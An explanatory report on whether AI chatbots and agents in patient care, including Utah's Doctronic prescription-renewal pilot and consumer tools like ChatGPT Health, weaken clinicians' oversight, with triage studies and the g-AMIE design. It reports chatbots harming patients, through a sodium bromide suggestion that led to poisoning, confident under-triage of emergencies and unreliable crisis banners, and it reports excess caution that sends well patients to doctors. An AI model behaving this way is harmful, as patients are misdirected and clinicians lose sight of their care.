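# AI Chatbots and Agents in Direct Patient Care: Do They Erode Professional Oversight?

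## What is professional oversight, and where do chatbots enter care?

Software now talks with patients about their health in roles that until recently belonged to doctors, nurses and therapists. A chatbot, or conversational agent, converses with a patient in text or speech. It may take a medical history, explain a test result or lead someone through a therapy exercise. An AI agent also takes actions, such as sending a prescription renewal to a pharmacy. Health care has long relied on licensed clinicians, who owe patients a duty of care, are bound by a professional code and can be disciplined. They treat patients themselves or supervise the people who do. Professional oversight is the power and duty of these clinicians to know about a patient's care, judge it, correct it and answer for it. Whether chatbots weaken this oversight depends partly on how much of it patients get today, which is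 less than one might expect.

### One renewal, two routes

When a patient in Utah has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years and the prescription runs out, the renewal request normally goes to a doctor's electronic inbox. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, in a letter quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), holds that a renewal takes "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because doctors need to adjust doses and watch for side effects and new drug interactions. For lisinopril, the doctor checks the record for recent blood pressures and for blood tests of potassium and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. If the pressure has dropped too low or the kidneys are working poorly, the doctor changes the dose or calls the patient in.

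Professional oversight can be limited in practice. For *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* (2021), Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues shadowed five physicians at a Finnish health centre while they renewed prescriptions, then held group discussions with seven others. The physicians had many requests and too little time for them. The medication list in the record was rarely up to date, and patients could not add information to an electronic request. The physicians felt that renewing prescriptions at times became a technical task rather than a therapeutic decision. The study included only twelve doctors in one municipality, so it cannot establish how common this is, but it does show how it happens.

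Doctronic, a New York company, uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions in Utah inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a government suspends named rules for a company during a monitored trial. State and federal law do not otherwise let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks her about eight topics: the drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including whether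 she has had her laboratory tests), allergies, and symptoms. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The chatbot asks the patient more than the Finnish doctors usually could, but it has less clinical information. Dispensing data don't include blood pressure or creatinine, so the system relies on what the patient reports for both. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, quotes a remark that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants lisinopril renewed, but Doctronic's system cannot. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients mention a headache or a rash at renewal, and somebody has to judge whether the drug is the cause. When the request goes to a doctor's inbox, a named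 person makes that judgment, and her licence depends on making it competently. Under the plan for Doctronic, a physician authorises every renewal for the first 250 patients, after which the system's approvals can go straight to the pharmacy.

### What binds a licensed professional

A licence is a state's permission to practise, which a clinician earns through training and examinations. It comes with a scope of practice, the set of acts the law allows that profession to perform. A pharmacist, for example, may dispense a drug and in some places renew a prescription, but may not perform surgery. Once a clinician takes on a patient, she owes a duty of care, and the law judges her conduct by the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably competent professional would give in the circumstances. She must also keep records so that the next clinician, or a court, can see what she knew and why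 she acted.

Licensing boards and courts can both hold a clinician accountable. A board can reprimand her, restrict her practice or take away her licence, even if no patient was harmed. A court can award damages for malpractice, but the patient generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused an injury.

These duties are easiest to see where a government has had to suspend them, as Utah did for Doctronic's AI system. Under the company's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice when the system authorises a prescription renewal. The system is also exempt from the requirement that telehealth providers, who treat patients at a distance, keep medical records and make them available to the patient. It meets the duty to document the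 patient's history and symptoms by following the interview procedure, and the duty to refer patients onward by following its escalation rules. The division also promises not to discipline clinicians who serve only as the named prescriber for these renewals and never deal with the patient. Injured patients keep every right to sue, but it is less clear whom they could sue successfully.

### Scripts and language models

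Most of the new systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes a reply by repeating this prediction, and further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Older chatbots follow a script in which people have written the questions, the permitted answers and the branches between them, so a "yes" to chest pain always leads to the same message. A clinician can read the whole script before patients use it, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model might write, because each reply depends on the wording of the entire conversation and usually also on chance. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare* points out that the same clinical facts can yield different diagnoses when the instructions to the model change, and that models do not typically indicate how uncertain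 they are.

Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, accept that patients can use some fixed-protocol programs largely without clinical monitoring. Their examples are Rejoyn, which clinicians prescribe for symptoms of depression, and reSET-O, which they prescribe for opioid use disorder. For open-ended, generative chatbots, they want a clinician to manage the care relationship, at least in the near term. A single inspection before release can cover much of what a scripted program will do, but someone has to keep checking a language model while it is in use.

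### Where the chatbots are

The Hastings Center describes language models that draft replies to patients' messages in a hospital's online portal. These models never address the patient directly, because a clinician edits and sends each reply and remains legally responsible for it. Other portals contain a chatbot for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where. People also bring their symptoms and troubles to consumer products such as ChatGPT, which are outside the health system.

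Kabrel and colleagues place mental health chatbots in the periods when no professional is present: before a patient seeks therapy, on the waiting list, between sessions, and after treatment ends. A weekly session takes up one of a patient's 112 waking hours a week. Chatbots can also handle intake by collecting symptoms and screening answers before a clinician takes over. Prescribing is the newest entry point and the only one of these where the software acts as well as talks. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies in Utah alone: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

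### Five oversight arrangements

Developers and regulators often promise a "human in the loop". The phrase covers any arrangement in which a person must or can intervene, but it doesn't specify when or how well. Kabrel and colleagues use it to mean that a clinician or care coordinator keeps responsibility for the patient, that the system's output comes in a form people can review, and that AI alone makes no clinically consequential decision. They don't require a therapist to watch each conversation in real time. Others mean much less by the phrase, so it is safer to ask what the clinician sees, when she sees it, and what she can still undo.

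| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When | What she can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior approval | The interview or a summary, with the proposed advice or action | Before it takes effect | The whole decision |
| Live monitoring | The conversation, message by message | While it runs | Everything still to come; she can correct a message the patient has read but not withdraw it |
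| After-the-fact review | Finished cases, all or a sample | Once the advice or action has taken effect | Remaining doses and later refills, but not tablets the patient has swallowed |
| Escalation only | Cases that a rule, the system or the patient passes on | At the transfer | The pending decision in those cases, and nothing in the others |
| No professional | Nothing, unless the patient mentions it later | Perhaps never | Whatever a later clinician happens to find in time |

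Prior approval leaves one gap, because the clinician reads the case only after the patient has talked to the chatbot. A chatbot that calls a symptom harmless may have caused harm before the doctor disagrees. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) closes this gap with a second rule, that the chatbot must hold back all individual advice until a primary care physician has authorised it. The paper reports a trial, with simulated consultations, of g-AMIE, a version of the diagnostic chatbot AMIE that takes the patient's history under this rule.

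Live monitoring gives the clinician the earliest chance to step in but takes the most staff time, since somebody has to be watching. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson writes that oversight lets clinicians review interactions, intervene in a crisis and correct the system's errors. He writes that his team's trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, had "human monitoring". That phrase could describe a clinician who follows a conversation live or one who reads it the next morning, and the difference is considerable for a suicidal patient.

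Doctronic could truthfully claim "physician oversight" at every stage of its plan, but the phrase would mean something different each time. Physicians would approve decisions in advance for the first 250 patients, review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. In that last stage, at least nine renewals in ten would go out with no physician review before or afterwards, unless someone escalated the case. Such sampling is a form of quality control that can reveal that the system handles kidney disease badly, but it does little for a patient whose case falls outside the sample. Three months into the pilot, every request still needed a practitioner's authorisation, according to the status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

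Utah combines all of them with escalation, in which the system, the patient or the pharmacist can send a case to a physician. Where escalation is the only safeguard, a difficult case reaches a physician only if it is recognized as difficult. The danger is that the software will classify such a case as routine and the patient will also think it is.

General-purpose chatbots already fit the last row of the table. Kabrel and colleagues observe that these chatbots operate without clinician oversight, follow no validated clinical protocol and belong to no care pathway.

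### Three meanings of "erosion"

People who worry that AI erodes oversight may have different losses in mind. One is the loss of contact, when the professional spends less time with the patient and learns less about her. Another is the loss of the professional's control over what the patient is told and given. The third is the loss of accountability, when no particular person or company answers for the outcome. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) draws similar distinctions. Its table of risks has separate rows for care relationships that run through an AI system, AI that carries out multistep tasks with limited human review, and harm for which responsibility is unclear among developers, hospitals and clinicians. The paper is a viewpoint article, and its table classifies concerns without measuring how often they come true.

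Separating these elements of oversight is useful because real care models reduce one and leave another intact. In the g-AMIE trial, the supervising physician had less contact with the patient because she did not conduct the interview, but she still authorised each diagnosis and treatment plan. When a chatbot drafts portal messages, the clinician bears full legal responsibility for the text, but her control over it may be nominal if she only skims it. This can happen because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

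Accountability can also be lost before physician approval is, and a check of the approval step alone would miss this. While physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal, the company's terms of service denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and disclaimed liability for malpractice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes to remove both clauses for the renewal service.

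### Medicine already delegates

Even before AI, physicians did not review every care decision. Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training, diagnose and prescribe, and some US states let them do so without a supervising physician. Standing orders let a nurse vaccinate anyone who meets written criteria. Under a refill protocol, staff renew a drug if the patient passes a checklist, and the prescriber hears only about the exceptions.

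Refill decisions are made without the prescriber more often than it may seem. One health system, described in the library of AAACN, a US association of ambulatory care nurses, has a central refill team of 19 pharmacy technicians, 10 nurses and 5 pharmacists, and the technicians too may approve or deny requests by protocol. Pharmacists at University Hospitals processed 3,750 diabetes refill requests in 2025 without involving the prescriber, according to Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacist Integration Into Refill Workflows Reduces Provider Burnout and Catches Safety Risks* (2026). British Columbia has let pharmacists renew some long-term prescriptions without the original prescriber's consent since 2009, according to *Effects of prescription adaptation by pharmacists*. *Exploring the Evolving Role of Pharmaceutical Services in Community Pharmacies* reports that patients with chronic conditions in Portugal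 can renew prescriptions at the pharmacy without going through primary care.

This kind of delegation does not necessarily make care worse. Pharmacy Times' *Moving Health Care Into the Future* cites a comparison at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, in which 49 per cent of patients had adequate monitoring of their medication when pharmacists led refill authorisation, against 29 per cent when physicians did. *Outcomes of a pharmacist-managed medication refill program* appears to be the study behind those figures. It reports that the pharmacist checked what monitoring was due and ordered the blood test or clinic visit before approving the refill, which probably explains the difference. The study was a quasi-experiment in 2011 and 2012, without random assignment, so the pharmacists' site may have differed in other ways.

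A physician in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* makes a similar point about the nurse practitioners who took over refills at MedStar Health, another US health system. The physician says they check the chart and notice when a patient has not had a visit for a year and a half, or when the last blood pressure was out of control. Shifting work to other staff can cost more, however. *Task shifting in primary care to tackle healthcare worker shortages*, a review of reviews, includes one review that found pharmacist-led management of heart-disease medicines as effective as care from general practitioners but more expensive.

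Talking therapy has even less supervision for chatbots to erode. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, the psychologist Robert Levenson notes that supervisors often double-check the work of therapists in training but rarely do so once training ends.

The fair comparison for a chatbot is therefore with supervision as clinicians practise it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes this argument, writing that covering clinicians approve refills from a queue with little individual review, that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and that Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office runs the pilot and has an interest in a low standard, and it admits that national data on how closely anyone reviews renewals are limited. It also acknowledges where the comparison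 fails. An emergency doctor without the patient's record can still examine her, and a local pharmacist may remember her. A text interview offers neither, and past laboratory values and blood pressures matter most when renewing long-term drugs for chronic disease.

Another difference, which the Office's comparison of information leaves out, is that Doctronic's software has no licence for a board to suspend. The delegates in these older schemes are licensed professionals, or technicians who work alongside them under a protocol. When a pharmacist renews lisinopril, the doctor gives up contact and some control, but the pharmacist's own licensing board can still discipline her for a careless decision.

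## What happens when patients rely on a chatbot with no professional involved?

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health use ChatGPT or one of its rivals outside any scheme like Utah's, and no clinician sees the question or the reply. KFF (2026), a US health policy research and polling organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults in late February and early March 2026. In the past year, 32 per cent had used an AI tool for health information or advice, 29 per cent about physical health and 16 per cent about mental health. Health professionals remained the most common source, at 80 per cent, followed by search engines at 68 per cent. Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so some people read a language model's answer without asking for one.

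Use is growing fast. A later KFF poll (2026), from May, found that 29 per cent of adults used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. Other pollsters, who asked different questions, found somewhat lower figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that one in four, or about 66 million people, have used AI for health information or advice. A Pew survey that PBS cites found that about two in ten get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

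OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, as Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Digital Health Insights gives the same number for ChatGPT Health, a dedicated feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, but a figure that large within weeks of a launch more likely describes ChatGPT as a whole. According to the same article, about 70 per cent of these health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Outsiders can't check these counts because only OpenAI holds the logs, but they fit what users told KFF in March, when 65 per cent named quick and immediate advice as a major reason for turning to AI.

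### Do users still see a doctor?

In a KFF poll, 58 per cent of people who had used AI for a physical health question said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 per cent for mental health. Some of the others may have had no reason to book an appointment, for example if they only wanted to know what a cholesterol result meant. The poll also didn't measure how many people would have gone to a doctor if they had had no chatbot, so it doesn't show how many missed care because they used one. The subgroups are also small, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points for physical health and 8 for mental health.

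About one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a professional, roughly twice the share among older adults. But in a West Health-Gallup survey, more than half of recent users said they research health questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor.

In the March poll, 16 per cent of adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care, and 7 per cent had used it to decide whether to seek professional help for their mental health. These figures attracted little attention, but they may be the poll's most important for professional oversight. A doctor who later hears about a chatbot's bad advice can still correct most of it, but a patient wrongly advised to stay at home may never see a doctor.

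### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues tested this kind of decision in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* describes the design. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or a model from the Command R family, or to use whatever sources they would normally use at home.

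When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, according to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Only 43 per cent of these users chose the right next step, Riddle reports. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a general practitioner who co-authored the trial, reports that chatbot users were less likely to identify the condition than people who relied on their usual sources, and no better at deciding where to seek care.

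In the conversations, participants left out important details, and the chatbots sometimes misread the details they were given. The chatbots often mentioned the correct diagnosis, but participants didn't notice it or had forgotten it by the time they gave their final answer.

Two participants given nearly the same scenario, a life-threatening condition, got opposite advice. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other described the headache in milder terms, and the chatbot told that person to take aspirin and stay at home. As Bean told Riddle, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." A doctor on the telephone would probably have asked the second person how bad the headache was and how suddenly it came on.

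*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the problem the preformulation gap and notes that clinicians close it by taking a history. It cites a classic outpatient study in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. On this account, most diagnostic work consists of getting the right facts from the patient. Exam questions already contain those facts, which helps explain how a system can pass medical licensing exams and still be of little help to someone with a headache.

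The trial has two weaknesses. The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them less clearly. The models tested are also old; GPT-4o dates from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Evidence on this is limited because most later studies test the model alone. The general practitioner who wrote for Gavi argues that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* gives some support to that view. In it, 16 ChatGPT models each classified 45 test cases ten times as needing emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The most accurate, o1-mini, got 78 per cent right, and accuracy did not improve overall from older to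 newer models. No patients took part, so the study can't show whether people have become better at using these systems or the systems better at questioning people.

A trial in China is closer to a repeat of the Oxford one. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva, a trial listing site, the researchers compare laypeople using the Chinese model DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors' decisions. The results should show whether the Oxford finding holds for another model, in another country and with about five times as many people.

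*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* takes a more direct approach. It tests models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction about a patient's entry to care. It checks whether each model asked the key questions before giving advice, corrected an unsafe plan, and left a summary from which a supervising clinician could take over. These are the right things to measure if the Oxford team is correct about the cause. The paper calls its study a structured demonstration, so it is weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

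### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days after the chatbot's launch. The team, based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether friends or family had commented on how serious the problem was. For each of the resulting 960 prompts, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines and their own expertise.

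In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended more care than necessary in 65 per cent of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

Newspapers and trade magazines widely repeated the 52 per cent figure, usually without saying how narrow its basis was. It came from 64 responses to four vignettes, which covered only a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the version of the asthma case with test results, the chatbot noted a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but justified delaying care because the patient could still speak in full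 sentences. When the researchers tested it on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta), none of its 128 responses underestimated the urgency.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. According to Digital Health Insights, the company's spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer in their paper that real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so a tool that fails with clean information is unlikely to do better with what they provide.

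Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this dispute. They ran the 60 original vignettes, without the added remarks or barriers, through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17 per cent of responses. When the researchers rewrote the same cases in a patient's style and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50 per cent. It fell to 21 per cent when they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single letter.

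The prose answers explain much of this swing. For the ketoacidosis patient who had no test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones at once and be seen that day. They added that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. The scorers counted this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which they marked as an error. A physician who checked a sample of such answers considered them safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

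This seriously weakens the 52 per cent figure as a general measure of danger. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in Australia, where they work and where OpenAI does not offer it. It also only partly supports OpenAI's point about follow-up questions. Only 37 per cent of the prose answers asked the patient anything directly, while 60 per cent made the decision to escalate depend on something the patient had to check or report. A nurse who gives that advice by telephone can ring back an hour later to ask about the glucose reading, but a patient using a consumer chatbot has to carry out the plan alone, perhaps while confused by the illness.

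Other tests of recent models have found fewer dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent advice line. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*.

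| Test | Systems and cases | High-risk or emergency responses rated too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health; asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six models; the same two illnesses | 17%, 21% or 50%, depending on the format |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1; high-risk respiratory questions | 4, 8 and 11 of 50 |
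| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots; psychiatric emergencies | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* | ChatGPT and Gemini; five emergencies | None |

The rates can't be used to rank the systems because each team chose its own cases and its own definition of an error. The teams also gave the system a clear account of the case, which the Oxford participants had trouble doing. NHS 111's checker missed one of the five emergencies in the last test, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye, but it referred that patient to a call with a nurse, who could have caught the mistake. Together, the tests suggest that current chatbots recognise well-known emergencies but are less reliable when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

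Purpose-built symptom checkers may have been safer than early chatbots. In the 2023 paper *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, emergency physicians reviewed advice for 37 emergency-department patients and rated it unsafe in 14 per cent of cases for Ada, Ada Health's symptom checker, 22 per cent for ChatGPT 4.0 and 41 per cent for ChatGPT 3.5. With so few patients, only the difference between Ada and ChatGPT 3.5 was statistically significant, and both ChatGPT versions have since been superseded.

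### Suicide risk

Some people who write to chatbots are in immediate danger of harming themselves. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The main automatic safeguard in ChatGPT Health is a banner that offers help and links to 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared inconsistently. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when the message also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered it. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients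 who had, although a specific method is usually a sign of greater danger. Such an inconsistent safeguard is a poor substitute for a person, although even without the banner, the chatbot's written reply could still urge the man to seek prompt professional help.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found better results when they asked chatbots directly to judge urgency. They gave 15 chatbots 112 written cases, each as a single long message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots rated 5.5 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were (uncertainty range 1.8 to 15.9 per cent), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Most of their other errors were on the side of caution. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for the study. Two authors are affiliated with Microsoft, which sells AI products and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

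When the chatbots missed an emergency, they had often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect herself, but recommended less than emergency care because she had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. They also reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so a user could not have told the bad advice from the good. The authors add that some psychiatric patients would never send messages like those in the test. A man in a manic episode may ask for help with a grand business plan, which a clinician would recognise as a symptom.

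### Why harm leaves so little trace

Bean's team could read the conversations in its trial, but almost nobody can do so outside a study. Digital Trends describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. He asked ChatGPT how, and it suggested sodium bromide as a substitute. He followed the advice and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. His doctors could not see the conversation, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had recommended bromide as food or named it as a chemical substitute for some other purpose, or whether it had given a warning.

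Kaicheng Yang and colleagues at Binghamton University, Stanford, Texas A&M and Indiana University use this case in a 2026 paper in *Nature Health*. When a doctor gives bad advice, the advice is in the patient's chart. When a drug causes harm, doctors can report it, and regulators can look for patterns in the reports. But a conversation with a consumer chatbot may be accessible only to the user and the company. The researchers want companies to let users access their own chat history and to build systems that flag harmful advice.

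Bromide poisoning is also unusually easy to notice, because it is so rare that doctors will ask where the bromide came from. But if a chatbot tells a man having a heart attack that his chest pain is probably indigestion, and he arrives at hospital a day late, he will look like any other patient who waited too long. Unless somebody asks him, the chatbot won't appear in his record. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often harm occurs, and they will over-represent unusual harms.

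*Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes a less dramatic version of the problem. A woman with a small breast cancer arrives at the clinic convinced she needs a mastectomy, because a chatbot told her that removing the whole breast gives the most protection. Long-term trials found that, for suitable patients with early cancer, mastectomy gave no survival advantage over breast-conserving surgery with radiotherapy. Her surgeon may simply respect what sounds like a firm preference. Sidiropoulou and colleagues call such exchanges with chatbots a "parallel pathway" that runs alongside treatment, appears in no record and has no professional responsible for it.

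The paper argues that a correct answer can still do harm. A chatbot may describe the average patient accurately to a woman who is not average, or reassure someone with a side effect of chemotherapy so that she doesn't ring the ward. The paper presents these as hypotheses and states that nobody knows how often they come true in breast cancer care. It cites two studies that explain why checking the text alone can mislead. In one, 97 per cent of responses to 908 real medical queries advised the user to consult a professional. In the other, physicians who deliberately probed chatbots for weaknesses judged 5 to 13 per cent of responses unsafe, depending on the model. Both findings can be true because a reply that advises the patient to see a doctor can also give her a reason not to.

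Clinicians can oversee a patient's care only if they know what care the patient is getting. A doctor can correct a colleague's prescription because it is in the record, but she may not know that a patient has consulted a chatbot. Sidiropoulou and colleagues suggest that clinicians routinely ask patients, without reproach, whether they have consulted an AI system. That would help with patients who come to an appointment, but not with those a chatbot has persuaded not to come.

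The lack of records also hides benefits. If a chatbot tells a woman with a swollen calf to go to hospital and the doctors there find a clot, her chart will probably mention the swollen calf but not the chatbot. Nobody can compare the lives saved with the lives lost when neither are recorded.

### Better than nothing?

Robert Wachter, a physician at UC San Francisco, encourages his patients to use chatbots. He told Riddle that their advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than what a second cousin would offer. Even Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" when access to care is limited. In KFF's March poll, 19 per cent of people who used AI for health said that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18 per cent that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.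 Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 per cent gave cost as a major reason.

For these people, the fair comparison is with what they would otherwise have done, not with a good doctor. The Oxford trial came close to making that comparison, because its control group also had no doctor and used whatever they would normally have used at home. The chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group did. On that evidence, the tools of 2024 were no better than a search engine and common sense, regardless of their medical knowledge. Wachter may well be right about today's models, but no trial of that kind has shown it yet.

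Friends and family can still influence the advice a patient gets. In the ChatGPT Health test, their remarks playing a problem down or up made the chatbot change its advice in 13 per cent of borderline cases, against 3 per cent without such remarks. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Most remained within what the physicians considered acceptable, so the effect was modest, but a patient whose cousin has told her not to worry may repeat that opinion to the chatbot.

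The same mistaken answer can hurt one patient and help another. Suppose a chatbot tells two people with early ketoacidosis to see a doctor within two days. The first has good insurance and was about to leave for the emergency department, so the advice delays her treatment when hours matter. The second has no insurance and had planned to wait it out. The advice is still wrong for him, but it may get him to a clinic sooner. Both cases count equally toward an under-triage rate, so working out the net effect would require knowing how many users are in each position. The polls show that both groups exist but give only a rough idea of their size.

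Excess caution is hardest on people who lack care. When ChatGPT Health was given only symptoms, which is all most people at home can provide, it recommended a doctor to 95 per cent of the patients who could have looked after themselves. An insured patient with a sore throat loses an afternoon by following that advice, while an uninsured patient has to pay for the visit or ignore the chatbot. People who learn to ignore it may do so again when they do need a doctor.

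Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that a good time to use a language model is just before or after seeing a doctor, and he discourages people from using one to judge an emergency. His advice is sensible for people who have a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 30 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults.

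## How well does care work when clinicians supervise every AI conversation?

In a few studies, clinicians read everything a medical chatbot wrote, either before the patient got any advice or during the conversation. The results are mostly encouraging, but the studies used actors or carefully selected patients, and some took more clinician time than an ordinary clinic could spare.

### Prior approval: g-AMIE

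Google tested prior approval with g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), which interviews patients by text and leaves all individual advice to a physician. Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that separating the interview from the advice lets the physician review the case afterward, so she doesn't have to follow the interview live.

The interview begins with the patient's main complaint, her symptoms and her medical history. Before each reply, the system updates a summary of the case and uses it to choose the next question. Once it has enough information, it lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis) and asks questions that help tell them apart. It then shows the patient its summary so she can correct it, invites any last questions and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

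Patients want a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may well give one. A second component therefore checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, with up to three attempts per reply. Google's definition of advice covers any diagnosis tailored to the patient and any recommendation of a test, treatment, referral or lifestyle change. When one actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE replied that it understood the concern but couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that time. It isn't always obvious what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 chatbot turns from earlier conversations, with only 80 per cent agreement.

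After the interview, a third component drafts a message to the patient and writes a note in a standard medical format, with sections for the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician sees the full transcript next to the note and the message. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

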